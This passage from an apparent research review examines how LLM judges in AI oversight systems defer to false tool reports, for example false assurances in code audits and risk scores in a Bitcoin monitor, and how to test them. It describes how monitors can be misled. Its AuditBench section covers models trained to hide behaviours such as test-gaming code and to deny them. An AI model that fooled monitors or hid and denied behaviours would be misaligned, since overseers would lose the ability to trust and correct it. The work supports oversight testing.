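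The physics and DNA experiments also allowed working in the solving task. Ten of the twelve models hardly used it, typically writing no more than 33 tokens. Gemma-4-31B was the clear exception. On electrical circuits, it adopted wrong answers in 93% of trials when it had to reply at once. When it could write out its working, it adopted them in 45% of the third of trials with the shortest working and 21% of the third with the longest. The circuits may also have been easier in the trials with longer working, but the fall from 93% is too large for that to explain.

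Gemma still adopted the wrong answer in 196 trials, and in 54 of them its own working contained every correct value. These 54 cases are much better evidence than the logic puzzles of a gap between checking a tool's answer and using the result of that check, because the model had worked out the right answer and gave the tool's instead.

The size of the gap depends on the task and the model. In a genetics task, Gemma-4-31B rejected every wrong answer when checking and adopted only 18% of them when solving, whereas Llama-3.1-8B adopted 98% of those it had rejected. More reasoning didn't always help. On DNA sequences, extra reasoning made some models accept wrong answers that they had rejected when answering in one word. On linear equations, Llama-3.1-70B hit its token limit in 13% of trials, often because it kept recomputing the solution and comparing it with the one in the prompt. An overseer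 needs a rule for cases in which the judge never reaches a verdict.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) offers another explanation for part of the gap. It tested whether models' verdicts followed from checklists the models had filled in, and often they didn't. When a tool computed the verdict from the checklist, the mismatch nearly disappeared in most cases, which suggests that the models had trouble combining the items rather than that they tended to ignore them. A designer can do the same by having the judge answer the separate questions and using ordinary code to compute the verdict, if a fixed rule can combine the answers.

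Requiring a check also seems to work better than leaving it optional. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave mathematics agents at most one corrupted tool result per problem. The corruption did the most damage to agents with no verification step, and requiring agents to reconsider the result removed much of the loss, though the test had only 31 problems. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), Oh, Heo and colleagues had agents predict the effect of an action, list specific ways it could be wrong, and test each one. The agent acted only if every objection failed its test. This procedure beat stronger baselines even with the agent's thinking mode off. In the solving tasks above, by contrast, the answer did not have to depend on a check.

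### Evidence from inside the models

Kawada and Kellis couldn't tell from answers alone whether a model had ignored a check or never made one, so they also altered the models' internal activations and observed the effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, they blocked layers 20 to 28, out of 32, from accessing the number in the report. The probability of the wrong answer fell to about a quarter of what it had been, close to its level with no report. Blocking random words in the question instead had almost no effect, so the report influences the answer through those later layers.

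Another experiment concerned a shortcut for checking arithmetic. The last digits of 4, 28 and 15 are enough to show that the answer to 4 × 28 + 15 ends in 7, so the shortcut rules out 138 but not 137. The researchers found a direction in the activations of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B that separated wrong answers with the right last digit from wrong answers without it. The separation was somewhat clearer in Llama. Pushing the activations along this direction raised Gemma's acceptance of the proposed answer from 37% to 53% but left Llama's answers almost unchanged.

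Llama's activations therefore contained information about the error that did not affect its answer. Finding information in a judge's activations with a probe doesn't show that the judge takes it into account. The result also suggests that a probe on the judge's activations might detect a bad tool report that the judge accepts, though nobody has shown this for oversight.

The researchers also asked Llama, before and after it answered each of 60 sums, whether the proposed answer was correct. All the proposed answers were wrong. Beforehand, Llama called 58 of them correct. It then gave the proposed answer as its own 28 times, and afterwards called 29 of them correct. When the researchers replaced part of its internal state so that it never gave the proposed answer, it called all 60 incorrect afterwards. An explanation that a judge writes after its verdict may likewise just follow from the verdict.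 But Llama had endorsed nearly all the wrong answers at the start, so the experiment doesn't show a model overruling its own correct rejection.

These interventions don't explain the results on logic puzzles. Most of the detailed work used arithmetic and two models with 8 billion parameters, though a wider test of where models read the report covered seven models. None of the experiments included the large proprietary models that companies often use as judges, or any model with its thinking mode on. Gemma-4-31B's improvement gives some reason to expect that a judge that reasons at length will do better, but it still failed 54 times, so this needs testing. Kawada and Kellis say the severity of the problem in deployed systems is still unmeasured.

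### Conflicts between a tool and a model's memory

In those experiments the researchers wrote the tool's reports. In many real systems the model also operates the tool, so a bad report can be the model's own fault. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models the same questions twice, once allowing only memory and once only tools, and counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed. The questions came from tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table gives shares of all questions for four of the models:

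| Model | Conflicts | Only the tool was right | Only memory was right | Both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| QwQ | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |

Always believing the tool would settle about half of GPT-4o's conflicts correctly but only 7% of QwQ's. The tools were presumably no worse in QwQ's case. QwQ probably chose the wrong tool, gave it the wrong input or misread the output. This is consistent with Kawada and Kellis's view that a tool's value depends on the model that uses it, though for a different reason. A developer who measures a tool's error rate with correct inputs may therefore overestimate how reliable it will be when a judge writes the inputs.

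The models then had to resolve the conflicts themselves. By the definitions in Cheng and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o answered wrongly in about 42% of the conflicts where only the tool was right, and in about 42% of those where only the model's memory was right. That is only slightly better than choosing between the two at random. These figures need some caution because the paper elsewhere describes them as shares of all answers, and because the models are old.

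Simple remedies had little effect. A prompt that warned about misinformation reduced GPT-4o's conflicts from 14.1% to 13.8%, and giving the model additional retrieved documents reduced them to 11.5%. These reductions may not be improvements, because a model that copied every wrong tool result would have no conflicts. The better measure is how often the final answer is right, counted separately for correct and incorrect tool results.

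## Testing whether the judge trusts its tools too much

Many developers can't measure a judge's probabilities before and after it sees a tool's report, because some models return only text. A simpler test is to give the judge each case twice, changing only the tool's report, and count how often the verdict changes. Psychologists ran tests like this on people long before anyone used language models as judges.

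### Automation bias in people

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it.

Much of the early research concerned pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. In the cases the article compares, students with the aid responded much less often than those who relied only on the flight instruments.

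*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both kinds of error in 120 medical students, who prescribed medicines for nine invented patients on simulated software. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The software warned about this medicine in some scenarios, did no checking in others, and in the rest missed it and warned about a safe one.

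| Software | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 49% | 7% |
| Correct warnings | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong warnings | 78% | 64% |

The students knew that the software sometimes made mistakes. They had instructions to check it against a drug reference, which they could open from the same screen. In the first row, students with no help missed the dangerous medicine half the time, so the faulty software accounts for only the additional 29 points in the last row.

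Experience only partly protects people from trusting a tool too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

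*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that the effect is strongest when a machine offers assurance that a case is normal. But the students in the prescribing experiment also obeyed most of the false alarms, perhaps because leaving out a medicine looked like the cautious choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. A rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, and the same is probably true of language models.

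### Changing only the tool's report

To test a judge, the overseer varies only the tool's report, keeping the case, model and instructions the same. Comparing a false report with a true one about the same part of the case isolates the effect of the falsehood. Using no report as the comparison would mix in a second effect, because even a true report can change a verdict by drawing attention to one part of the case. Running the judge with no report still shows which cases it gets right alone.

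Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models that answered questions with a web search, summarised documents with help from another language model, and did arithmetic by running code. They altered the part of each tool's output that was relevant to the answer and counted how often the false content appeared in the model's final answer. They then repeated the count using only items the model had got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

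| Tool | False content adopted, all items | False content adopted, items the model got right alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is the better evidence of deference. A model that doesn't know an answer has little choice but to use the tool, and a search result should often outweigh an old memory of a fact that changes. But the models also gave up more than half of their correct answers about facts that never change. All 14 named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they answered without search results, and several switched to Albert II after reading altered ones. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still gave up 33–40% of the answers they had got right.

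For code, six models adopted the false content 40% of the time when a tool call returned it, but only 2% of the time when the same output appeared in the user's message. The two rates were similar for search. A test that pastes tool output into a prompt may therefore badly misjudge a system in which the judge calls the tool itself.

Counting how often a judge agrees with its tool is easier than any of this, but agreement alone is hard to interpret. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) had agents sort research papers by subject. The agents could call a graph neural network, a model that here made predictions from the citation links between papers. An agent running on Qwen2.5 7B gave the tool's answer about 98% of the time, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version did so about 60% of the time. On papers whose citation links were mostly with papers on other subjects, the tool was right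 only 30% of the time. Following the tool was still an improvement, even if the agent did so blindly, because the agent working without tools was right on only 16% of those papers.

Wang and Vemuri measured how much accuracy the agent lost by deferring to the network. They compared the agent's accuracy with an imaginary selector's, which always picks the best of three answers: the agent's answer with the network, its answer with a simpler lookup tool, and its answer with no tool. The selector was 12 to 22 points more accurate. This gap overstates the avoidable loss, because the selector is given the right answer. Rules that used only information available at the time closed between a sixth and a third of the gap. The agents also never had the network and the lookup tool together, so part of the gap comes from a better tool that they could not have chosen.

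### True and false notes on the same code

*Trusting the Tool*, by ZhiHong Liu and Shuyao Gao, is the most careful of these tests for a judge that reads evidence from a narrow tool. The judges audited C and C++ functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program). Each function came in two versions, one with a known security flaw and one in which the project's developers had patched it. A good auditor should flag the flawed version and clear the patched one.

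Liu and Gao wrote a static analyser that lists each risky operation in a function, such as reading from an array. For each one, it notes which safety checks hold every time the program reaches that point and which the function doesn't guarantee. The main set had 187 pairs, and the judges audited them under six conditions:

| Condition | Notes in the prompt | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | None | 374 |
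| All true | Everything the analyser reported | 374 |
| Relevant true | Only notes about the operations that the patch affected | 189 |
| Irrelevant true | Only concerns about other operations | 183 |
| False assurance | A vulnerable function, with notes that the missing check exists | 83 |
| False alarm | A patched function, with notes that an existing check is missing | 97 |

One vulnerable function used a number as an array index without first checking that it wasn't negative. According to the false assurance, line 12 made this check, but line 12 only returned −1. The judge could refute every false note in the study by reading the function. The most informative comparisons are between false notes and true notes about the same operations.

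Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by about 2 points in the two models tested, and the 95% interval for one of them ran from −3 to +7. Relevant notes gave a slightly larger gain that could also be chance. The false notes had clearer effects. The first four models gave these results:

| Model | Flaws found: true notes | Flaws found: false assurance | Patched functions cleared: true notes | Patched functions cleared: false alarm |
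|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances made deepseek-chat miss flaws it had otherwise found. It became more accurate when given false alarms, apparently because a note about a missing check directed it to the relevant line, where it saw that the check was present. No false alarm significantly lowered accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations that Liu and Gao eventually tested.

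### Why accuracy can hide deference

With deepseek-chat as the judge, false assurances reduced the number of correct verdicts by nine across 83 functions, while false alarms increased it by eight across 67. Someone who pooled the two kinds of false note would see only one fewer correct verdict across 150 functions, and might conclude that the judge ignores bad evidence.

A judge's general leaning toward one verdict can also hide deference to its tools. With true notes, qwen-plus called 77% of the functions vulnerable. False alarms can change few verdicts from a judge that already flags nearly everything, and such a judge may keep flagging a flawed function even after a false assurance has made it less suspicious. False assurances seemed to have no effect on qwen-plus on the main set, but on 141 other vulnerable functions they cut the share of flaws it found from 89% to 78%.

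Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

$$\Delta_{\text{as}} = P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{relevant true notes})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{al}} = P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{relevant true notes})$$

$$A = \Delta_{\text{as}} - \Delta_{\text{al}}$$

The first shift uses vulnerable functions and the second uses patched ones. A shift of 1 means the false notes turned every verdict towards their claim, 0 means they had the same effect as true notes, and a negative value means they moved verdicts away from it. The asymmetry $A$ is positive when judges follow false assurances more than false alarms.

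Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing the first four models' results, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models from four companies. The average asymmetry was +0.16 (95% interval +0.10 to +0.24). False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 11 points on average, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 6. The asymmetry was positive in six of the seven models. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged 79% of functions even with true notes and followed neither kind of false note. In four models, false assurances significantly lowered the share of flaws found, by 13 to 19 points. No outside party recorded when the researchers made the prediction, but the result is large enough, and consistent enough across companies, to take seriously.

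If a judge always gives a verdict, the two shifts are its losses of accuracy on vulnerable and patched functions, so the measure is less new than it looks. The improvement comes from reporting the two losses separately, which an ordinary table of results can also do. The asymmetry could also arise if a judge leaned towards "safe" whenever its notes were false, whatever they claimed. Its first shift would then be positive and its second negative, making $A$ positive. Verdicts alone can't rule this out, so the judges' written answers matter.

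### Whether judges check what tools report

In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When given a false alarm, the models typically quoted the check from the line in question and called the note a false positive. They more often repeated a false assurance as fact and moved on. Unlike a note that something is missing, which prompts a search, a note that it is present gives the judge a reason to stop looking.

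False assurances might be harder to refute because the judge has to establish that a check is absent. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the same claims in a separate call and asked only whether the code supported them. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, and wrongly refuted only 2% of the true assurances. So the model could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't verify it during an audit.

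Difficulty may still explain part of the asymmetry. A single surviving false note can make an audit go wrong, and deepseek-chat refuted every false claim in 48 of 57 patched functions but only 36 of 57 vulnerable ones. This check covered only that model. Another model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms on the main set.

Wang and Vemuri's agents also failed to check whether their tool's prediction was likely to be wrong. Besides a predicted subject, the tool offered a separate score meant to show this, and the agents could make up to six calls. In 83% of cases, the 7-billion-parameter agent made one call, read the predicted subject and answered.

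A judge can also notice a problem and adopt the false report anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where they had adopted a false result from code. One model mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and the correct value in 73%. For the other, the figures were 96% and 64%. Across all the models, only 4% of the final answers that adopted false content from search or code included a warning to the user. Missing a problem calls for a different remedy than noticing it and adopting the report anyway, so a test should record both the judge's verdict and whether it disputed the report.

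### A risk score in a cryptocurrency monitor

Static-analysis notes contain specific claims that a judge can check. A risk score gives the judge much less to check, and many oversight systems put one in the judge's prompt. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines one such system, which looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions.

One detector gives each transaction a risk score, and another scores the wallets linked to it. An investigating agent gathers evidence, and a second agent retrieves relevant regulations. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, reads all this and gives a verdict. If the judge flags the transaction, a check called the gate cancels the flag unless the retrieved regulations support it. Finally, a fixed rule flags the transaction if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90, whatever the judge decided.

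To test the judge by itself, the researchers gave it identical evidence twice, once with a risk score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. They also tried three other models and a second prompt. The system's own prompt told the judge to match its verdict to a risk level based on the score, whereas the second prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate. The table shows how many percentage points more often each judge flagged a case when the score was high:

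| Judge | Readable facts, system's prompt | Readable facts, neutral prompt | Real transactions, system's prompt | Real transactions, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (in use) | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The 28 cases with readable facts were invented descriptions of activity that clearly broke or followed a quoted regulation. When the score contradicted these facts, the judge in use followed the wrong score in 96% of calls. Llama 70B did so in 16% and Qwen 14B in 42%. The judge's instructions partly explain this, since the neutral prompt halved the score's effect on that judge.

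On the real transactions, it is reasonable for the judge to follow the detector's score. The dataset hides what its features mean, so the judge can't interpret the other numbers it sees, and the detector ranks transactions fairly well (its AUC is 0.87). Qwen 14B flagged nothing, so its zero isn't a sign of independence. A test of deference needs cases in which the judge has enough evidence to tell when the score is wrong.

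### Which component made the decision

A judge that copies a score may still have little effect on what the system does. To find what caused the flags, Chaughule and colleagues switched components off in every combination and averaged how much switching each one on changed the chance of a flag. This average is the Shapley value. Over 120 cases, the system flagged 58.7% of the time. The wallet rule contributed 55.4 points, or about 94% of the total. The judge added 11.9 points, all on legitimate transactions, and the gate removed 8.7.

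The researchers also separated the two routes by which the transaction's risk score could affect the outcome. Let $Y(s_R, s_J)$ be the chance of some decision when the fixed rules read the score $s_R$ and the judge reads the score $s_J$. Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.9 then has two effects:

$$\text{direct} = Y(0.9,\ 0.1) - Y(0.1,\ 0.1), \qquad \text{through the judge} = Y(0.1,\ 0.9) - Y(0.1,\ 0.1)$$

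Measuring a score's direct effect and its effect through the judge requires giving the rules one score and the judge another, which is easy in software. The judge flagged none of the samples when it saw a score of 0.1 or 0.3, and all of them at 0.7 or 0.9. But the system's final flag rate rose by less than 4 points, because the gate rejected nearly every flag the judge raised. A flagged case goes into a suspicious activity report only if its risk score is at least 0.70. The score's direct effect on this decision was 32 points, and its effect through the judge was zero, because the rule excludes a case with a score of 0.1 whatever the judge decides.

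So the judge deferred almost completely to the score, and fixed rules determined most of the decisions. Its fluent explanations, which cited regulations, would have misled readers about why the system flagged a transaction. The citations were also weak evidence. When the researchers replaced the regulations in the invented cases with ones that didn't apply, the judge still flagged 90% of the violations. In 50 of the 123 flags it raised with these wrong regulations, it quoted one as its reason. Every quotation passed the system's citation check, which confirms only that the quoted text exists.

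The components that did determine the system's decisions were poor at distinguishing illicit transactions from legitimate ones. Among transactions from a later period that the first detector had rated low-risk, the system flagged 46% of the illicit ones and 38% of the legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

Hiding the score from the judge didn't make the judge independent. Without a visible score, Llama 8B flagged every case. The evidence also reflected the score, because the investigating agent had seen it and worked differently on high-scoring transactions, for instance in how many wallets it looked up. A simple classifier could tell high-scoring cases from low-scoring ones with an AUC of 0.80 using only such differences. A fair test without the score therefore has to hide it from every component that gathers evidence for the judge.

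In the same study, the judge at first appeared to have no influence because the server's length limit was cutting its prompt short. In a later run with the same limit, it gave no verdict in 70% of cases. The researchers also tested a separate system in which a language model writes reports on computer activity that a detector has flagged. The model described all 26 examples as attacks, although 18 were harmless. It still called all 26 malicious when the researchers removed the alert from the prompt and asked for a plain verdict, so it was inclined to see attacks even without an alert to defer to.

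### Scores from earlier judges

In a cascade, a judge may see the verdict of the component that reviewed the case before it. An earlier score can act as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it even when it carries no information. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. Some prompts gave no history, some described the text as a revision, and some also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4.

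The full history lowered the average rating in all eight models, and the 95% interval excluded zero in seven of them. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but under 0.03 for two of the Llama models. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Ratings of code reviews changed least.

A judge that believes an earlier evaluator gave a text a low score has some reason to lower its own, so part of the drop could be sensible. If so, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the rating much more than one of 3.9. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the average rating fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included a history, and the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. The size did matter on a summary. The history also contained more than the score, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop the score itself caused.

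The second experiment is closer to oversight. An older classifier had sorted messages from marketing campaigns into three categories, one of them prohibited content. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong, according to human labels. It corrected 22% of them when it saw no earlier label, but only 11% when it saw the classifier's label.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also took 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and assigned each a wrong label. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of them correctly without a history, and it changed 17 of those (10%) to the assigned wrong label when it saw a history. Across all 219 messages, it chose the assigned wrong label 11% of the time without a history and 19% with one. The 11% is a useful control because GPT-4.1 had not seen the assigned labels.

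### A test protocol

The test first needs a set of cases that people have confirmed as bad or harmless from evidence the judge can read. The overseer runs the judge on each case three times without the tool. This shows which cases the judge reliably gets right alone, how often its verdict changes between identical runs, and whether it leans towards flagging or clearing.

Each case then needs a true report and a false one about the same fact. If an agent deleted a failing test, the true report might be that the project had 42 tests before the session and 41 afterwards, while the false assurance would be that it had 42 both times. If the number of tests stayed at 42, the false alarm would be that it fell to 41. In both cases, the judge can find the correct counts in the transcript. Given Kawada and Kellis's results, some of the false reports should contain the judge's own typical mistakes.

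The overseer should deliver the reports to the judge the way the real system does and keep everything else in the prompt the same. If an agent gathered the evidence, the overseer should check that the agent didn't see the report under test, then save the evidence and reuse it. Repeating some runs with an unchanged report gives a second estimate of random variation.

For every run, the overseer records the judge's verdict, whether the judge's answer disputed the tool's report, and what the whole system did. It should count missing verdicts separately, because treating them as "safe" or "wrong" could create a false effect or hide a real one. It should also keep the results for false assurances separate from those for false alarms.

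### How many cases the test needs

Because each case appears with both reports, the useful information comes from the verdicts that differ. If the false assurance made no difference, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. McNemar's test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. In Liu and Gao's result for deepseek-chat, false assurances lost ten correct verdicts and gained one, which gives a probability of $24/2^{11}$, or 1.2%. For deepseek-v4-pro, the drop in accuracy was larger, but the sample had only 29 functions. It lost four correct verdicts and gained none, which gives a probability of 12.5%.

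If the false reports lose a share $p_b$ of correct verdicts and gain a share $p_c$, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_b+p_c} + 0.84\sqrt{p_b+p_c-(p_b-p_c)^2}\right)^2}{(p_b-p_c)^2}$$

The table applies this to a steady judge, which gains 1% of verdicts by chance, and to a less steady one, which gains 5%:

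| Net loss of correct verdicts | Cases needed, 1% gained | Cases needed, 5% gained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 218 | 469 |
| 10 points | 92 | 155 |
| 15 points | 57 | 85 |
| 20 points | 41 | 57 |

These are minimums, and the exact form of the test needs slightly more. They also cover only one kind of false report, so a full test needs that many bad cases for false assurances and that many harmless cases for false alarms. Liu and Gao's 83 functions were about enough to detect the 11-point drop they found. When they pooled 290 functions from three sets, deepseek-chat lost 40 correct verdicts and gained 16. This drop was smaller, at 8 points, but the evidence for it was stronger (p = 0.002). Detecting an asymmetry of 0.16 in a single judge would take about 120 cases of each kind if a fifth of its verdicts changed.

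Running the same cases many times is a poor substitute for more cases. If the effect varies between cases with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and random variation adds $\sigma_r$ to each run, then $m$ runs on each of $n$ cases give an average with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nm}}$$

Running each case more times shrinks only the second term. With both standard deviations at 0.3, running 20 cases 100 times each gives a standard error of 0.067, while running 200 cases once each gives 0.030 with a tenth as many runs. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected over 185,000 valid ratings, but these covered only 20 texts. They therefore calculated their intervals by resampling texts, and Claude's interval was −1.14 to −0.25 even with about 24,000 calls.

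A small test can easily miss real deference, so a judge that passes one may still defer to its tools. The formula Gao used for alarm thresholds also applies here. If none of 59 independent false assurances changes the verdict, the overseer can be 95% confident that such reports change fewer than about 5% of verdicts on similar cases. If the test is also used to choose among several prompts, the chosen prompt needs to be tested again on new cases.

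The measured deference matters more the more often the tool is wrong. Suppose the tool gives false assurances in 5% of bad sessions, and the judge, like deepseek-chat, then catches 64% of those sessions instead of 75%. In 1,000 bad sessions, the judge would miss five or six more than if those reports had been true. That might be acceptable if the tool is useful. But if the tool's errors are all in one programming language that it reads badly, the whole 11-point loss falls on sessions in that language, and the overall average would hardly show it.

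## Testing whether the judge neglects or overrides its tools

Tests for deference assume that the judge has read a report and may have believed it too readily. A judge can also fail to benefit fully from a good tool. Suppose the judge reviewing the session with the deleted test can call a tool that counts the project's tests at two points in time. The judge might never call it. It might use the tool incorrectly, for instance by comparing two points after the deletion and getting 41 both times. The tool might distract the judge if the report also lists 40 style warnings and the judge focuses on those. Or the judge might read a correct report that the count fell from 42 to 41 and override it, concluding that the tool must have miscounted.

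All four failures can lead to the same wrong verdict, so the verdict alone doesn't show which remedy is needed. For example, a better prompt for reading reports won't help if the judge never requests a report.

### Telling the failures apart

| Failure | What to look for in the log | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge never calls the tool | No call before the verdict | Put a correct report in the prompt and see whether verdicts improve |
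| The judge calls the tool badly | Calls about the wrong file, time or question | Rerun the tool with inputs written by an expert |
| The tool distracts the judge | Fewer independent checks, mostly of leads from the tool | Compare a report from another case with no report |
| The judge overrides a correct report | A correct report, then a verdict that contradicts it | Establish the disputed fact independently |

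The log has to record the order of events, because a call made after the verdict can't have informed it. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built such a log in *From Evidence to Action* for agents that take actions like issuing refunds. It records each fact the agent obtained, which call produced it, and what it is about. Looking up one charge doesn't count as evidence about another, even if the amounts match. A fixed program then checks whether the agent had every required fact before it acted.

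The researchers tested five models, each with two kinds of agent software, for ten combinations in all. When the agent should have investigated and then done nothing, it stopped before finishing the investigation in 22–63% of runs. When the case called for one action, 37–67% of the runs in which the agent tried to act had it doing so before it had all the evidence. Once agents had the evidence, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time. Most failures therefore happened before the agents had the evidence, rather than because they misread it. Three of the combinations were right at least 95% of the time when they judged proposed actions on the same cases without having to investigate, but succeeded in at most 52% of cases when they had to investigate and act.

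In another experiment, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases. Three agents each still acted in 20 to 23 of them. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the affected tool at some point, so almost none of these failures happened because the agent never called it, although some calls may have come too late. The researchers then gave the agents the tools' responses directly, including the gap left by the missing record. Each agent still acted in 13 to 18 of the cases, so better retrieval would have prevented only some of the errors.

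### Investigating models with hidden behaviours

The most detailed evidence on neglected tools comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, one of which worked better.

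An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. There were 16 runs per model in each condition.

Three of the tools changed how the agent prompted the model. Prefilling forced the model to start its answer with chosen words, user sampling had it write the user's next message, and text completion had it continue raw text outside any conversation. Each also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. Five other tools read or altered the model's activations. The last tool supplied conversations from Petri, an automated auditing system that puts a model through prepared scenarios.

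| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the tools that worked on activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools left the agent below the no-tool baseline, and the best was only 2.1 points above it. An overseer who had tested only on the easiest models would have adopted tools that lower the success rate on the others.

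Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, and the scoring didn't penalize wrong guesses, so these success rates don't measure how often an agent makes false accusations. An agent that made nine false accusations and one correct one would get full credit.

### Why useful tools did not help the investigator

In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it, but this neglect can't fully explain why the tool didn't help. Having the tool lowered success by 0.5 to 1 point overall. If an unused tool has no effect, the whole drop came from the third of runs that used it, where success must have been 1.5 to 3 points lower than without the tool. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no reason to think that more calls of the same kind would have helped.

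The agent often called its tools poorly. When prefilling, it tended to start the model's response with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. The scaffolded versions used the same basic techniques with better and more varied prompts, and gained 16 to 23 points over chat alone. Some of that gain comes from the second model's extra work, so it doesn't isolate the effect of poor calls.

Petri's summaries distracted the agent. After reading them, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without the tool, and in half of the runs with Petri it used its questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. With the summaries, the agent identified deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering hurt the agent's results more, because the steered models falsely reported faults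 and the agent went looking for them.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe another problem, in which the agent reads a correct report but doesn't see what it implies. For the model that cheats on programming tests, one tool found internal features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing more and more enthusiastic, which was its hidden behaviour, but the agent took this for sycophancy. Either failure might look like an override in a log, although the agent hadn't rejected anything. One way to distinguish this kind of failure from an override is to name the correct behaviour and ask the judge whether the report supports it. If the judge says yes, it had enough evidence but hadn't thought of that behaviour. This should be less of a problem for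 a judge with a fixed question, such as whether an agent deleted a failing test, because the rubric already names the behaviour to look for.

A tool could make a large difference when it suggested the right idea. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, raised that to eight by pointing the agent towards AI policy.

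### Tools that changed predictions without improving them

A tool can fail to help even when the judge calls it and gives weight to its output. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with behaviours that nobody had implanted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B read a short function with parameters named "max" and "min", and in 26 of 30 answers it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

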